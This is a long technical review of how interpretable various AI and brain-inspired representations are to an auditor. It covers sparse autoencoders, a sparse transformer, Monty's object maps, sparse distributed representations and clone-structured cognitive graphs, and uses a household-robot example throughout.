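Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder's dictionary had one with a similar trigger and a similar contribution to the reconstruction. Only 30% of 131,000 features were shared in dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 32,000 in dictionaries for a much smaller model. Across nine dictionaries for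 the smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, and some of those were easy to interpret, so an auditor with a single dictionary would have missed features found only in the others.

Dictionaries trained with the λ Σ |z_i| penalty shared more features across seeds than those with a fixed limit on active entries, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries had found over 90% of features shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds, but similar scores do not guarantee similar features. A brain-scale model would need larger dictionaries, and overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased dictionary size.

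Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the problem look less serious. They trained 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. They studied a different model from Paulo and Belrose, and their test was looser because it compared only what each feature added to the reconstruction.

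Removing unstable features changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to fragments of spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

The unstable features also occupied nearly the same region of the activity space in every run, but each run divided that region into different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and kept those that reappeared most often. The resulting dictionary was more stable and reconstructed the activity almost as well.

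Paulo and Belrose blame the training objective, which has many separate low points, so different starting weights lead to different ones. The 1996 objective has the same problem because it multiplies strengths by dictionary elements, and both have to be learned. Two robots with the code built in could still learn different latents, even if they had seen the same rooms in the same order. But an auditor would not have to choose between dictionaries for a given robot, since it would have only one, and its planner would use that one.

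### Plausible features from random parts

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. This is probably largely because a random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and text already has regularities that an autoencoder can pick up.

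Autoencoders whose directions stay near their random starting values also do almost as well as fully trained ones, even on a trained language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that they scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for finding single entries that matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model without disturbing others.

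The same team made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active entries per input, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features, much as the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed rare concepts.

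The tests would be weak even without sparsity, because interpretability scores measure only whether a description fits the inputs that activate an entry. Even a random direction can respond to a describable set of inputs, as Olshausen and Field's random dictionary hinted early on. A built-in code could pass such a test just as easily. But an auditor of a built-in code knows that the model computes with the listed units, which nobody can assume for a dictionary fitted from outside.

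Sparse coding favours common features because of its reconstruction term. A feature that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to the average error, so training is unlikely to give it a dictionary entry. A predictive hierarchy that minimises average prediction error would have the same bias, and its separate memory for surprising episodes might have to compensate.

### A language model with the list built in

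In the most direct test of a built-in code so far, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026, *Sparse Transformer*) trained small five-layer transformers on simple children's stories. In their main model, each layer has 8,192 units in the block that transforms each position in the text, and only the 8 most active keep their values. The attention parts stay dense.

To measure how interpretable a unit was, the researchers had a language model describe what activated it and then use that description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model's units averaged 0.866. An ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and an ordinary one with as many units as the sparse model scored 0.667, so sparsity accounted for most of the gain. Among 20 units the researchers examined by hand, one responded to planning verbs, one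 to loud noises and one to the moral at the end of a story.

They then traced the model's prediction for a sentence about Jack, who was hungry and went looking for something to do next. The model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 units reproduced 95% of that probability with all the other units in these blocks switched off. When they switched off only those 11, 20% of it remained. They repeated the search on 15 other sentences, and 14 of them needed no more than 50 units to reach 95%, with a median of 12. An auditor could read a circuit of that size in a few minutes.

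Because the researchers knew the model's real units, they could check how well a sparse autoencoder recovered them. They gave it the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, and its entries matched the real units with an average score of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, scored 0.709. So the list fitted afterwards to the block's output differed a lot from the list the model used.

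The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the ordinary transformer to predict text equally well. Across the study's 35 models, cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. In the widest and sparsest model, 23% of the units were almost never active.

The result is encouraging, but children's stories contain few concepts, and all 35 models started from the same random seed, so the study cannot show whether another run would learn the same units. The interpretability test is also poor at detecting absorption. It checks a unit against ten passages where the unit is inactive, so a unit for shut doors that did not respond to locked ones would pass unless one of the ten included a locked door. The score of 0.866 is close to the 0.87 of the autoencoders with random directions, although the models and texts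 differed. The circuits are better evidence than the score because switching units off tests what they do.

### What neurons in the brain respond to

The best biological evidence for sparse coding comes from the visual cortex, but it covers only edges. At later stages of processing, the most striking evidence comes from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and the areas around it) to find where seizures start. Some neurons there, called concept cells, respond to very different photographs of one person and even to the person's written name. These cells look like entries on a list of features that an auditor could read.

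A cell that responds to only one picture in a session may also respond to things the patient wasn't shown. A patient may see a hundred or so pictures. If a cell responds to one in a hundred, and the pictures are a fair sample, it would respond to about 300 of the 30,000 kinds of object in Biederman's estimate. A label based on the session would then be correct but incomplete. Concept cells also belong to a memory system, so in the design that Rao and colleagues propose, they would correspond better to the separate memory at the top than to the layers that predict the camera input.

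Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, respond to combinations, such as a particular object under a particular rule just before a particular movement. This mixed selectivity can help a network, because later neurons can pick out many different combinations with a simple weighted sum. A robot's planner might benefit in the same way from a unit that responded only to "locked door, child present, errand outside". Such a unit would be hard to name, and a strong sparsity penalty could encourage it, since one active unit is penalized less than three.

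The set of neurons that responds to a familiar place or smell may also shift over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A model with fixed weights will not drift, but a robot that keeps learning might. The experiments with random seeds suggest that many different dictionaries work almost equally well, so small daily updates could move the robot from one towards another. Its maker could replay the same test scenes every night and compare which latents responded. This would reveal the drift but not what the new latents meant.

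## Cortical-column models and what their object memories show

A list of active features can show that a handle and a rim are present without showing their relative positions. According to the Thousand Brains theory, which Jeff Hawkins and colleagues have developed over the past decade, the cortex mainly learns how features are arranged. The theory builds on neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex repeats one basic unit, the cortical column.

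### A model of the object in every column

Each column gets input from only a small patch of skin or retina, yet Hawkins and colleagues propose that it learns models of whole objects as fingers and eyes move. A fingertip on a mug feels one spot at a time, but if the column tracks where on the mug the fingertip is, it can attach each sensation to a location. The locations belong to a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object, so the handle keeps its coordinates when someone turns the mug. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) explains that, according to the theory, columns track these locations with neurons similar to grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

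Many columns sense the same object at once, so a brain would hold many separate models of a mug, hence the name Thousand Brains Theory. The columns vote on which object they are sensing, which lets them identify it faster than any one column could alone.

In a generative hierarchy, a latent for a whole object would sit near the top. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) instead describes the cortex as a heterarchy, in which some regions feed others but they also work in parallel, each with its own connections to structures below the cortex. An auditor of the household robot could not expect to find the back door represented in one place, because every column that had sensed the door might hold its own representation.

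### How Monty recognises an object

The Thousand Brains Project, a research group that includes Hawkins, builds AI systems on these principles. Its first system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe the design in *The Thousand Brains Project*, and Leadholm and colleagues give the mathematics. Sensor modules process the input, learning modules act as columns, and a motor system moves the sensors.

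A sensor module receives a patch of 64 by 64 pixels from a simulated camera that also measures depth. It reduces the patch to a message giving the central point's location relative to the body, the directions in which the surface faces and curves there, and extra features such as colour and the amount of curvature. All the modules use this message format, so an auditor who learns it can read every message.

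A learning module turns these messages into models of objects. In the published tests, researchers give it each object's name and orientation during training. For a new object, the module creates an empty coordinate space. Whenever the sensor moves, the module rotates the movement to match the object's orientation and adds it to the current location. It then stores the surface direction and features at that location after a single exposure. To avoid near-duplicates, the module adds a point only if it lies more than 1 cm from the stored ones or differs clearly from its neighbours, for example by 0.1 in hue, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments*.

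To recognise an object, the module has to work out which object it is, how the object is rotated and where on the object the sensor is. Each hypothesis is a guess at all three, with a score for the evidence supporting it. After the first observation, every stored point of every known object becomes a possible location. For each one, the module calculates the rotation that would line up the stored surface with the observed one. Because it calculates rotations instead of choosing from those used in training, it can recognise an object at a new angle.

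Suppose the sensor starts on the side of an object and moves 5 cm to the right. If the object is a mug with its handle on the right, the sensor should now be on the handle. If it is a soup can, the sensor should still be on a smooth wall. Sensing a thin, strongly curved surface raises the score of the first hypothesis and lowers the score of the second. It also lowers the score of the same mug turned halfway round, since the handle would be on the left.

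Shape counts for more than colour. A surface facing the wrong way can lower a score, while a wrong colour leaves it unchanged. Leadholm and colleagues justify this by noting that people recognise a heart symbol in any colour. The rule works less well when colour matters, as with locks that show red when shut and green when open.

The module stops when its best hypothesis leads all others by a preset margin, or after 500 steps. If the leading hypotheses are all rotations of the same object and this set stays almost unchanged for long enough, the module classifies the object as symmetric.

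When there are several modules, each one sends its hypotheses to the others. Suppose one sensor touches the rim of a mug and another touches the handle. Before voting, the first sensor's module shifts each of its guessed locations by the offset between the two sensors. The second module then raises the scores of its own hypotheses that lie near the shifted locations. Two modules that both detect something mug-like therefore don't reinforce each other if their positions don't match.

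Monty also chooses where to move its sensor next. With a finger-like sensor, it follows strongly curved parts such as a rim without using its stored models. It can also compare its two leading hypotheses by aligning their stored points, then move the sensor to the point on the first model that is farthest from the second. If the first is a mug and the second is a soup can, that point is on the mug's handle.

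### What a person can read from a stored object

Monty stores an object as a list of points in three-dimensional space, and a plot of those points looks like a dotted copy of it. Someone looking at the plot of a mug can see that it is a mug, which side the handle is on, and what colours Monty recorded. Places the sensor never reached appear as holes.

This largely solves the labelling problem for physical objects. Researchers supplied the names in Monty's published tests, and a version that learned without supervision would have to number its models. Most people could still name an object such as a mug within a few seconds from a plot of its numbered model, whereas Byrnes's node 1984357 had only links to other numbers. The plot is needed because Monty held about 4 million numbers after learning 77 objects, or roughly 52,000 per object, and nobody could make sense of such a list line by line.

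The plots also help with tracing, because at any step an auditor can list the hypotheses with their scores and see which combination of object, rotation and location scores highest. In one test, Monty first sensed the handle of a spoon, which looks much like the handle of a fork. It then jumped to a place where its models of the two objects differed, and the scores quickly separated. The reason for the jump is explicit in the system's variables, so an auditor doesn't have to infer it from behaviour.

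An auditor can also follow learning closely, because Monty adds a point to one object's model and leaves the other models unchanged. If the household robot learned this way, its maker could list every point the robot had added during the day, grouped by object.

The maps are less useful for checking the claim that the back door is locked. A map of the door could include a bolt across the frame, but "locked" means that the door will stay shut when pushed, and a map of surfaces does not record that. Monty could store the bolted and unbolted door as two objects. The auditor could then read which one was the leading hypothesis, but neither map would show what happens after a push. Leadholm and colleagues list objects that move or show complex behaviour, and actions that change the world, among the things they have not yet addressed.

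The maps also leave out the order in which Monty sensed things. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026), a preprint from outside the project, argues that this contradicts the theory, which treats perception as a sequence. It proposes encoding each observation in the timing of simulated nerve impulses, and gives three testable predictions about when that would help. Order matters for the robot, since someone has to slide the bolt before pulling the handle. But timings would be harder to plot than a cloud of points, so this fix could make the model somewhat less readable.

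Clay and colleagues say they chose explicit graphs for Monty partly because people can interpret them, and that later versions may replace them with "more inscrutable" parts. Monty's readability therefore comes from a design choice in the first version, and the theory does not require it.

### Test results

The most detailed published tests, by Leadholm and colleagues, use the YCB set of 77 common household objects, such as mugs, cutlery and boxes of food. A simulator presented Monty with one object at a time, in 14 orientations during training. The noise included random errors of about 2 mm in location and 2° in surface direction.

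| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Orientations used in training, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Orientations used in training, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations, no noise | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, with noise, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Leadholm and colleagues measured orientation error only when Monty had identified the object correctly. For symmetric objects, they used the tied orientation closest to the true one. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the last column look better than it would if all errors were counted.

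The blue test gives the best evidence that Monty uses its stored maps to recognise objects. Monty had not trained on these objects in blue and could not use colour to tell them apart, yet it identified nearly three-quarters of them from shape, compared with the 1.3% expected by chance.

Monty also learns from few examples. After one view of each object, it named about half of them correctly. A vision transformer (a transformer that takes images as input) trained from scratch on the same views for 75 passes named about 30% correctly. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, although its average orientation error was still 46°. A vision transformer already trained on 14 million photographs named objects about as well as Monty but was worse at judging orientation. Monty was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because the researchers kept its sensor in one place. The objects had plain backgrounds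 and exact depth readings, which made them easier to recognize than objects in a real kitchen.

In another test, Monty learned the 77 objects one after another without revisiting earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier objects fell slightly as the collection grew, because similar objects became easier to confuse. The pretrained vision transformer overwrote most of what it had learned. Monty partly avoids this by adding storage for each new object, though it uses only 4 million numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million.

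The movements an auditor can explain most easily are those to the point that best separates two hypotheses, but they helped only a little in these tests. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.4%, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. With voting, Monty needed fewer steps as the researchers added modules, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

### Objects made of other objects

Storing every object as one cloud of points is wasteful when objects share parts. A mug with a company logo would need a complete new model even if Monty already had models of the mug and the logo. A compositional model would store the mug and the logo once each, plus an entry for the logo's position and angle on the mug. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* proposes that many of the long-range connections between regions of the cortex serve this purpose, but it doesn't present a working system.

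Composition would give an auditor something like a parts list instead of a cloud of points. The robot's model of the back door might be stored as "door, with bolt at this location", and the auditor would need to label the bolt only once to cover every door in the house. Composition would also add a new source of error, since a mistake in the bolt model would affect every door model that used it.

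Leadholm and colleagues did not test compositional objects. The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes a plan to put logos on common objects such as mugs and bowls, teach Monty the parts separately, and then test whether it can tell them apart when they appear together. The team has built a first dataset and reports Monty's performance on it in the project's benchmark documentation. The team still wants a more complex dataset that tests whole scenes and generalisation.

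The team also had to decide what to count as success, which it discussed in a recorded meeting, the Thousand Brains Project's *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations* (2025). If a sensor rests on the logo of a mug, "logo" and "mug" are both correct, and different columns may give different answers. A month later, in the project's *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025), the team considered scoring Monty by its prediction error, which needs no agreed names for the parts. It also discussed the difficulties of using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, as a test. In January 2026, the team was still debating whether to publish a paper on compositional models or spend the time developing Monty further (Thousand Brains Project, *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models*,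 2026).

Scoring by prediction error would suit a robot that learns alone, but it might not show an auditor how the model divides objects into parts. A model that split the door into upper and lower halves might predict the camera's images as well as one that split it into door and bolt.

### Sparse patterns and what their overlap means

The sparse distributed representation is one candidate for replacing Monty's coordinates with something closer to what neurons do. It is a long row of bits, most of them off, in which the whole pattern stands for something. Hawkins's company Numenta developed models around this idea before Monty. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding is also sparse, but the theory behind sparse distributed representations is mostly about how reliably one pattern can be told from another.

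Suppose a pattern has 2,048 bits with 40 of them on. There are about 10⁸⁴ such patterns, so a system will not run out of them. Two unrelated patterns share an average of 40 × 40 / 2,048 = 0.78 on bits, because each bit that is on in the first has a 40 in 2,048 chance of being on in the second. About 45% of unrelated pairs share no on bits, and another 37% share exactly one. Only about one pair in 1,100 shares five or more, and one in 700 million shares ten or more.

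Because accidental overlap is so rare, a system can accept partial matches. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015) gives the example of patterns with 40 active bits, of which 20 must match, so the system can still recognize a pattern after noise changes half of its active bits. With 2,048 bits in total, an unrelated pattern would match by accident less than once in 10²⁵ tries. A lower threshold tolerates more noise but allows more accidental matches.

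A neuron can detect a pattern of active cells through connections to only some of them. In an example from *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016), 300 cells are active and one segment of a neuron's branch has connections to only 30 of them. If 12 active connections count as a match, the chance of a false match is about one in 10¹². When noise changes 60 of the 300 cells, the chance of missing the pattern is below one in 10 million. An auditor who could record only a tenth of the cells in a pattern might therefore still recognise it reliably, if someone had already identified it.

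If learning gives similar things overlapping patterns, an overlap far above 0.78 bits suggests that two things share some meaning, but not which meaning. Suppose the robot's pattern for the back door shares 12 bits with its pattern for the garden gate. Those bits might stand for "can be locked", "leads outside", "made of wood" or "the owner checks it at night". An auditor could not determine from the overlap whether the robot represents the door as locked.

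Similarities between Monty's object maps are easier to explain. When researchers compared its evidence scores for ten objects, the objects fell into groups of cutlery, boxes and cups. The cups without handles were closer to each other than to the mug, and an auditor could see why by plotting the models together and looking at the handle. Twelve shared bits can't be plotted this way, so the auditor would have to collect other patterns that contain them and work out what those patterns have in common, which requires labels for the patterns.

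The search also gets harder as the store grows. In a store of a million unrelated patterns, about 880 would share five or more bits with the back door's pattern by chance. Requiring ten shared bits removes nearly all of these, but also any real relation that takes up only six or seven bits. Labelling individual bits wouldn't help much. With a million concepts and 40 active bits each, an average bit is active in about 19,500 concepts. Unless all of those concepts have something in common, the bit is polysemantic, like the units in a transformer.

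### Beyond household objects

Monty has models of 77 objects, less than a thousandth of the 100,000 concepts in the lowest estimate for one adult. The computation it needs for recognition grows in proportion to the number of models it stores, so a million objects would need about 13,000 times as much as 77 did. Leadholm and colleagues expect to reduce this by merging models and sharing parts between them. Merging would leave fewer plots to label, but a change to a shared part would affect many objects, making a day's learning harder to review.

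Hawkins and colleagues believe that people also store abstract subjects, such as mathematics and society, in reference frames. Monty's published tests cover only physical objects, so there is no example of such a map. It would probably be much harder to interpret than a map of a mug. People can read a plot of a mug because they already know what height and width are and have seen mugs. To read a map of something like the household's rules about who may go out alone, an auditor would first have to find out what each direction in the space stood for. Someone would also have to label the features stored at each point, which would be abstract instead of colours and curves. The robot's reasons for keeping a child indoors would mostly be abstract in this way.

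Redundant models add to an auditor's work even for physical objects. Learning modules in Monty send each other hypotheses but never share their stored models. If a thousand of Hawkins's 150,000 columns each modelled the same million concepts, there would be a billion models. Labelling them all would take 17 million hours, compared with 17,000 for one set. An auditor could check a sample, because models of the same mug should look alike, but each column learns from its own patch of input, and some models will be incomplete or wrong.

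In the voting tests, the system gave its answer once two modules had reached a conclusion, no matter how many modules there were. Two modules with a wrong model of the back door could therefore determine what the robot did there, even if the auditor had sampled a hundred other modules and found the bolt in each one's model.

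## Clone-structured cognitive graphs, which can be drawn

Monty's map of the back door records its surfaces but not what happens when someone pushes it. A cognitive map could record that, because it is a learned graph of states and the moves between them. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn such a graph from a stream of observations and actions. The researchers expect the resulting graphs to be "easy to interpret and manipulate". Dileep George had earlier worked on a theory of the cortex at Hawkins's company Numenta.

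### The same observation in different situations

A closed door may look the same from indoors whether or not it is locked. George and colleagues call such observations aliased. Suppose the household robot hears the owner either lock or unlock the back door, then sees a closed door and pushes. The handle sticks if the owner locked the door, and the door opens if the owner unlocked it. A model with a single state for "closed door" doesn't retain which sound the robot heard, so it predicts the same probabilities for the two outcomes after either sound. If the two cases are equally common, half of its probability goes to sequences that never happen.

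Two copies of the "closed door" state solve the problem, one reached after locking and one after unlocking. A data-compression method from 1987 also copied states, but its rule of thumb could create copies without limit. George and colleagues instead fix the number of copies, or clones, in advance and use a learning algorithm to determine how each one is used.

Their model is a restricted hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between states that nobody observes directly. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The restriction is that each state can produce only one observation. If C(x) is the set of clones that produce observation x, the probability of a sequence is

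P(x_1, …, x_N) = Σ P(z_1) Π P(z_{n+1} | z_n)

z_n is the hidden state at step n, the product runs from step 1 to step N − 1, and the sum runs over every path on which each z_n is in C(x_n). To include actions, George and colleagues replace P(z_{n+1} | z_n) with P(z_{n+1}, a_n | z_n), the probability of taking action a_n in state z_n and reaching z_{n+1}. The actions are only numbers, and the model has no information about what they mean, such as whether action 0 is "north" or "push".

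Because of this restriction, each state comes with part of its label, the name of its observation, whereas Byrnes's numbered nodes had no labels. The auditor still has to find out what distinguishes one clone of "closed door" from another, and can do so by following the links. If pushing leads from clone 1 to a stuck handle and from clone 2 to an open door, "locked" is a reasonable label for clone 1. It could still be wrong, because the same clone might also represent jammed doors, which have stuck handles too.

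### Learning what each clone is for

The learning algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. The first uses the current transition probabilities to work out how likely it is that the system moved from state i to state j at each moment:

ξ_n(i, j) = α_n(i) T(i, j) β_{n+1}(j) / (the same product summed over all i and j)

T(i, j) is the current probability of moving from i to j. The term α summarises the evidence from everything up to step n, and β summarises the evidence from everything after step n + 1. The second step adds up these expected moves and converts them into new probabilities:

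new T(i, j) = Σ_n ξ_n(i, j) / Σ_j Σ_n ξ_n(i, j)

In the door example, suppose the random starting values give "owner locks" a 0.6 probability of leading to clone 1 and 0.4 of leading to clone 2, while "owner unlocks" has a 0.4 probability of leading to clone 1 and 0.6 of leading to clone 2. Each clone is equally likely at first to lead to a stuck handle or an open door.

| Round | Locking leads to clone 1 | Clone 1 leads to stuck handle | Probability given to the correct outcome |
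|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.574 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The small difference at the start grows until clone 1 represents "locked". If the starting values had been swapped, clone 2 would have represented "locked", and if they had been exactly equal, the clones would never have separated. Real problems are harder, and George and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds to learn one small room. For a larger maze, they restarted from 1,000 random starting points.

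### From a table of transitions to a drawing

A model with 16 observations and 70 clones of each has 1,120 states and 1,120 × 1,120 = 1,254,400 possible transitions for each action. Each step of learning considers only the 70 × 70 = 4,900 transitions from clones of the current observation to clones of the next, which reduces the computation.

After training, the researchers use an algorithm called Viterbi decoding to find the single most probable path of states through the training sequence. They then delete every state not on that path, which leaves few of the possible transitions. If the agent had wandered around a room of 12 by 12 squares, a perfect result would keep 144 states and 528 one-way links between neighbouring squares, about one in 2,400 of the possible transitions.

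George and colleagues did this for a room of 6 by 8 squares. The model started with 360 states, with 20 clones per observation, which implies 18 different observations. The decoded path used 48 of those states, one for each square. They also report that a model learned a room of the same size with only four colours.

To draw the result, they plot each remaining state as a dot in the colour of its observation, connect the states that follow one another, and use a standard program to arrange the dots. The plot shows a grid of 6 by 8 dots, although the model is not told that the room is flat or rectangular. An auditor could recognise a corner by its two neighbours and a square along a wall by its three.

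Planning uses the same graph. The researchers fix the current state and the goal, pass probabilities forward until they reach the goal, and then pass them backward to recover the actions. An auditor can therefore trace a plan as a path on the drawing, and can block a link to see whether the plan changes. When George and colleagues blocked one route, the model found another that was also as short as possible. This makes tracing, the third step of an audit, much easier than in most networks.

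The model also gives a probability for every clone at each moment, so an auditor can see when it is uncertain. The simplest predictive-coding networks do not show their uncertainty. In one experiment, two patches of floor looked identical. While the agent was on one of them, the probability was split between the clones for both patches, and it shifted to the correct clones as soon as the agent stepped off.

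### What the graphs recovered

In that experiment, George and colleagues also tested whether the model could join separate experiences. They sent an agent on a random walk of 10,000 steps through each of two rooms that shared a 3-by-3-square corner patch. The trained model merged the shared patch and joined the rooms into one map, so it could plan a route between places the agent had never visited in the same walk. It kept separate a third patch that looked the same as the shared one.

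The model can also merge places it should keep apart. When only the squares near the walls looked different from one another, it learned the 6 by 8 room perfectly but could not distinguish a few squares in the middle of a 9 by 11 room. An auditor who saw only the drawing would see a slightly smaller room and might not notice that squares were missing.

It can also split one place into several states. In a maze where two routes to the same destination shared a corridor, the model learned a separate chain of clones for each route, much as some neurons in rats respond to a place only when the animal is on a particular route. In another test, an agent ran four laps of a track before getting a reward, and the model used a different clone for each position on each lap. If the robot had one clone for the back door when it came from the kitchen and another when it came from the hall, an auditor who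 checked only the first could miss what the robot predicted when it came from the hall. The auditor would find both by searching for every clone of the same observation.

A learned graph can also be reused in a new place with the same layout. George and colleagues froze the transitions their model had learned in one room and had it relearn only which observation belonged to which state. After 20 steps along the edge of a second room, the model could plan shortcuts through squares the agent had not visited.

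### Circuits for words and lists

The same method works on text if each word counts as an observation and the only action is to move to the next word. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023), Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to study how a sequence model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. They say these graphs are interpretable, unlike transformer language models.

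In drawings of these graphs, the word "bank" has one clone on the path through "river bank resort" and another on the path through "one bank robber". Clones can also merge contexts. If "bread and butter" and "milk and honey" pass through the same clone of "and", the model also accepts "bread and honey". A reader can see why in the drawing, where two arrows enter that clone and two leave it. The same kind of merging could lead the robot to expect the garden gate to behave like the back door, and the drawing would show that too.

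Another drawing shows a circuit that reverses a list of five letters. The researchers apply it to new symbols with a procedure called rebinding. The model first works out how strongly the rest of the sequence predicts each item. Items that match a confident prediction stay as they are. Where the model confidently predicted a different symbol, the procedure connects that symbol's clones to the new one and leaves the transitions unchanged. The model can then use an invented word such as "dax" wherever the context predicts "pencil".

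Rebinding would complicate an audit because it changes what some states stand for while the graph keeps its shape. A state that an auditor had labelled "closed door" might later stand for a closed gate. Rebinding changes only a few entries at a time, though, so an auditor could read a list of the changes.

Swaminathan and colleagues also trained a graph on artificial text generated from five "concepts" that shared a vocabulary. With 50 clones per word, the plotted graph formed five clusters, one for each concept, and the model predicted the most likely next word at least 95% of the time when the examples were eight or ten words long. With 10 clones, its accuracy fell below 75%. The model therefore needed many more states to perform well, which makes a drawing harder to read.

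They suspect that transformers contain similar mechanisms. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers forced a transformer to pass its information through a small set of discrete codes and then recovered cognitive maps from those codes. The paper notes that the rest of the transformer stayed dense, so the map came from a separate analysis and the network did not plan with it directly.

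### Comparison with the hippocampus

George and colleagues proposed the model as a theory of the hippocampus, so its states might resemble those in a brain. *Space is a latent sequence* (preprint 2022, journal version 2024) develops the theory further. Its central idea is that the hippocampus learns sequences and that maps of space result from this. In an interview with the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, George explained that animals have no built-in GPS, so they have to learn locations from what they sense one moment after another.

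Recordings from mice roughly fit this picture. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues followed thousands of neurons while mice learned to collect rewards on two slightly different tracks in virtual reality (*Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, 2025). Bingman's summary of the result, *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning* (2025), says the responses changed gradually until separate groups of neurons represented the two tracks, like the states of a simple machine. Clone graphs behave similarly. When George and colleagues stopped training early, many clones were active in several mazes, but after full training the mazes shared far fewer clones. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) describes clone graphs as closely aligned with data on how the hippocampus forms maps.

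The match supports the theory's account of how states separate. It is weaker evidence that a brain-like system would be readable, because each state in the mice was a pattern across many neurons, and experimenters knew the tracks in advance. Researchers also disagree about whether a brain could run the learning algorithm. George and colleagues think synaptic changes that depend on the timing of nerve impulses approximate it well. According to *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration*, the learning rules in such models are generally not local, and the modeller still has to choose the number of clones.

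### From symbols to camera images

The graph needs discrete symbols such as "closed door" as input, but a robot's camera produces images, and two images of the same door are never identical. Nikzad and colleagues therefore put a small image network in front of the graph. The network turns each image into a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a few learned codes, which the graph treats as its observation. During joint training, the network passes on a probability for each code instead of a single choice, so the graph's prediction errors can adjust the image network by backpropagation.

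Their agent walked through four grid worlds in which each square showed a handwritten digit, with a new image of that digit on every visit. They report that the system recovered most of the connections between squares and added few false ones. The worlds were very small, with 4 to 10 codes each, but the system learned its symbols instead of receiving them.

Learning the symbols gives an auditor more work, because someone has to look at the images assigned to each code and name it. The image network also has the same labelling problems as any other network. Because the graph's errors also shape the codes, a code could group images by what happens next instead of by how they look.

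Extracting the map can also hide rare events. Nikzad and colleagues found that a map of every learned transition contains weak false links, so they keep a link only if the decoded path crosses it in more than 0.2% of the steps. In a walk of 10,000 steps, any link crossed 20 times or fewer disappears. This is sensible for measuring a room's layout, but a safety audit often concerns rare events. If the robot had led a child through the back door twice in that walk, the drawing would omit the link.

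### Millions of states

The table of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states. For a model as large as Byrnes's, with 10 million nodes, the table would have 10¹⁴ entries for each action, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Engineers can avoid storing most of it, since pairs of observations that never follow each other need no entries.

Drawing does not become easier in the same way. At one square centimetre per node, 10 million nodes would cover 1,000 square metres, about four tennis courts. The number of links per node is a bigger problem than size. A drawing of a room is clear because each square has at most four neighbours, which all fit beside it on the page. With 100 links per node, as in Byrnes's example, no flat arrangement could keep every linked pair close together, and crossing lines would fill the page long before the model reached a million nodes. An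 auditor could still list the links of a single state to check one claim, but would no longer have an overview.

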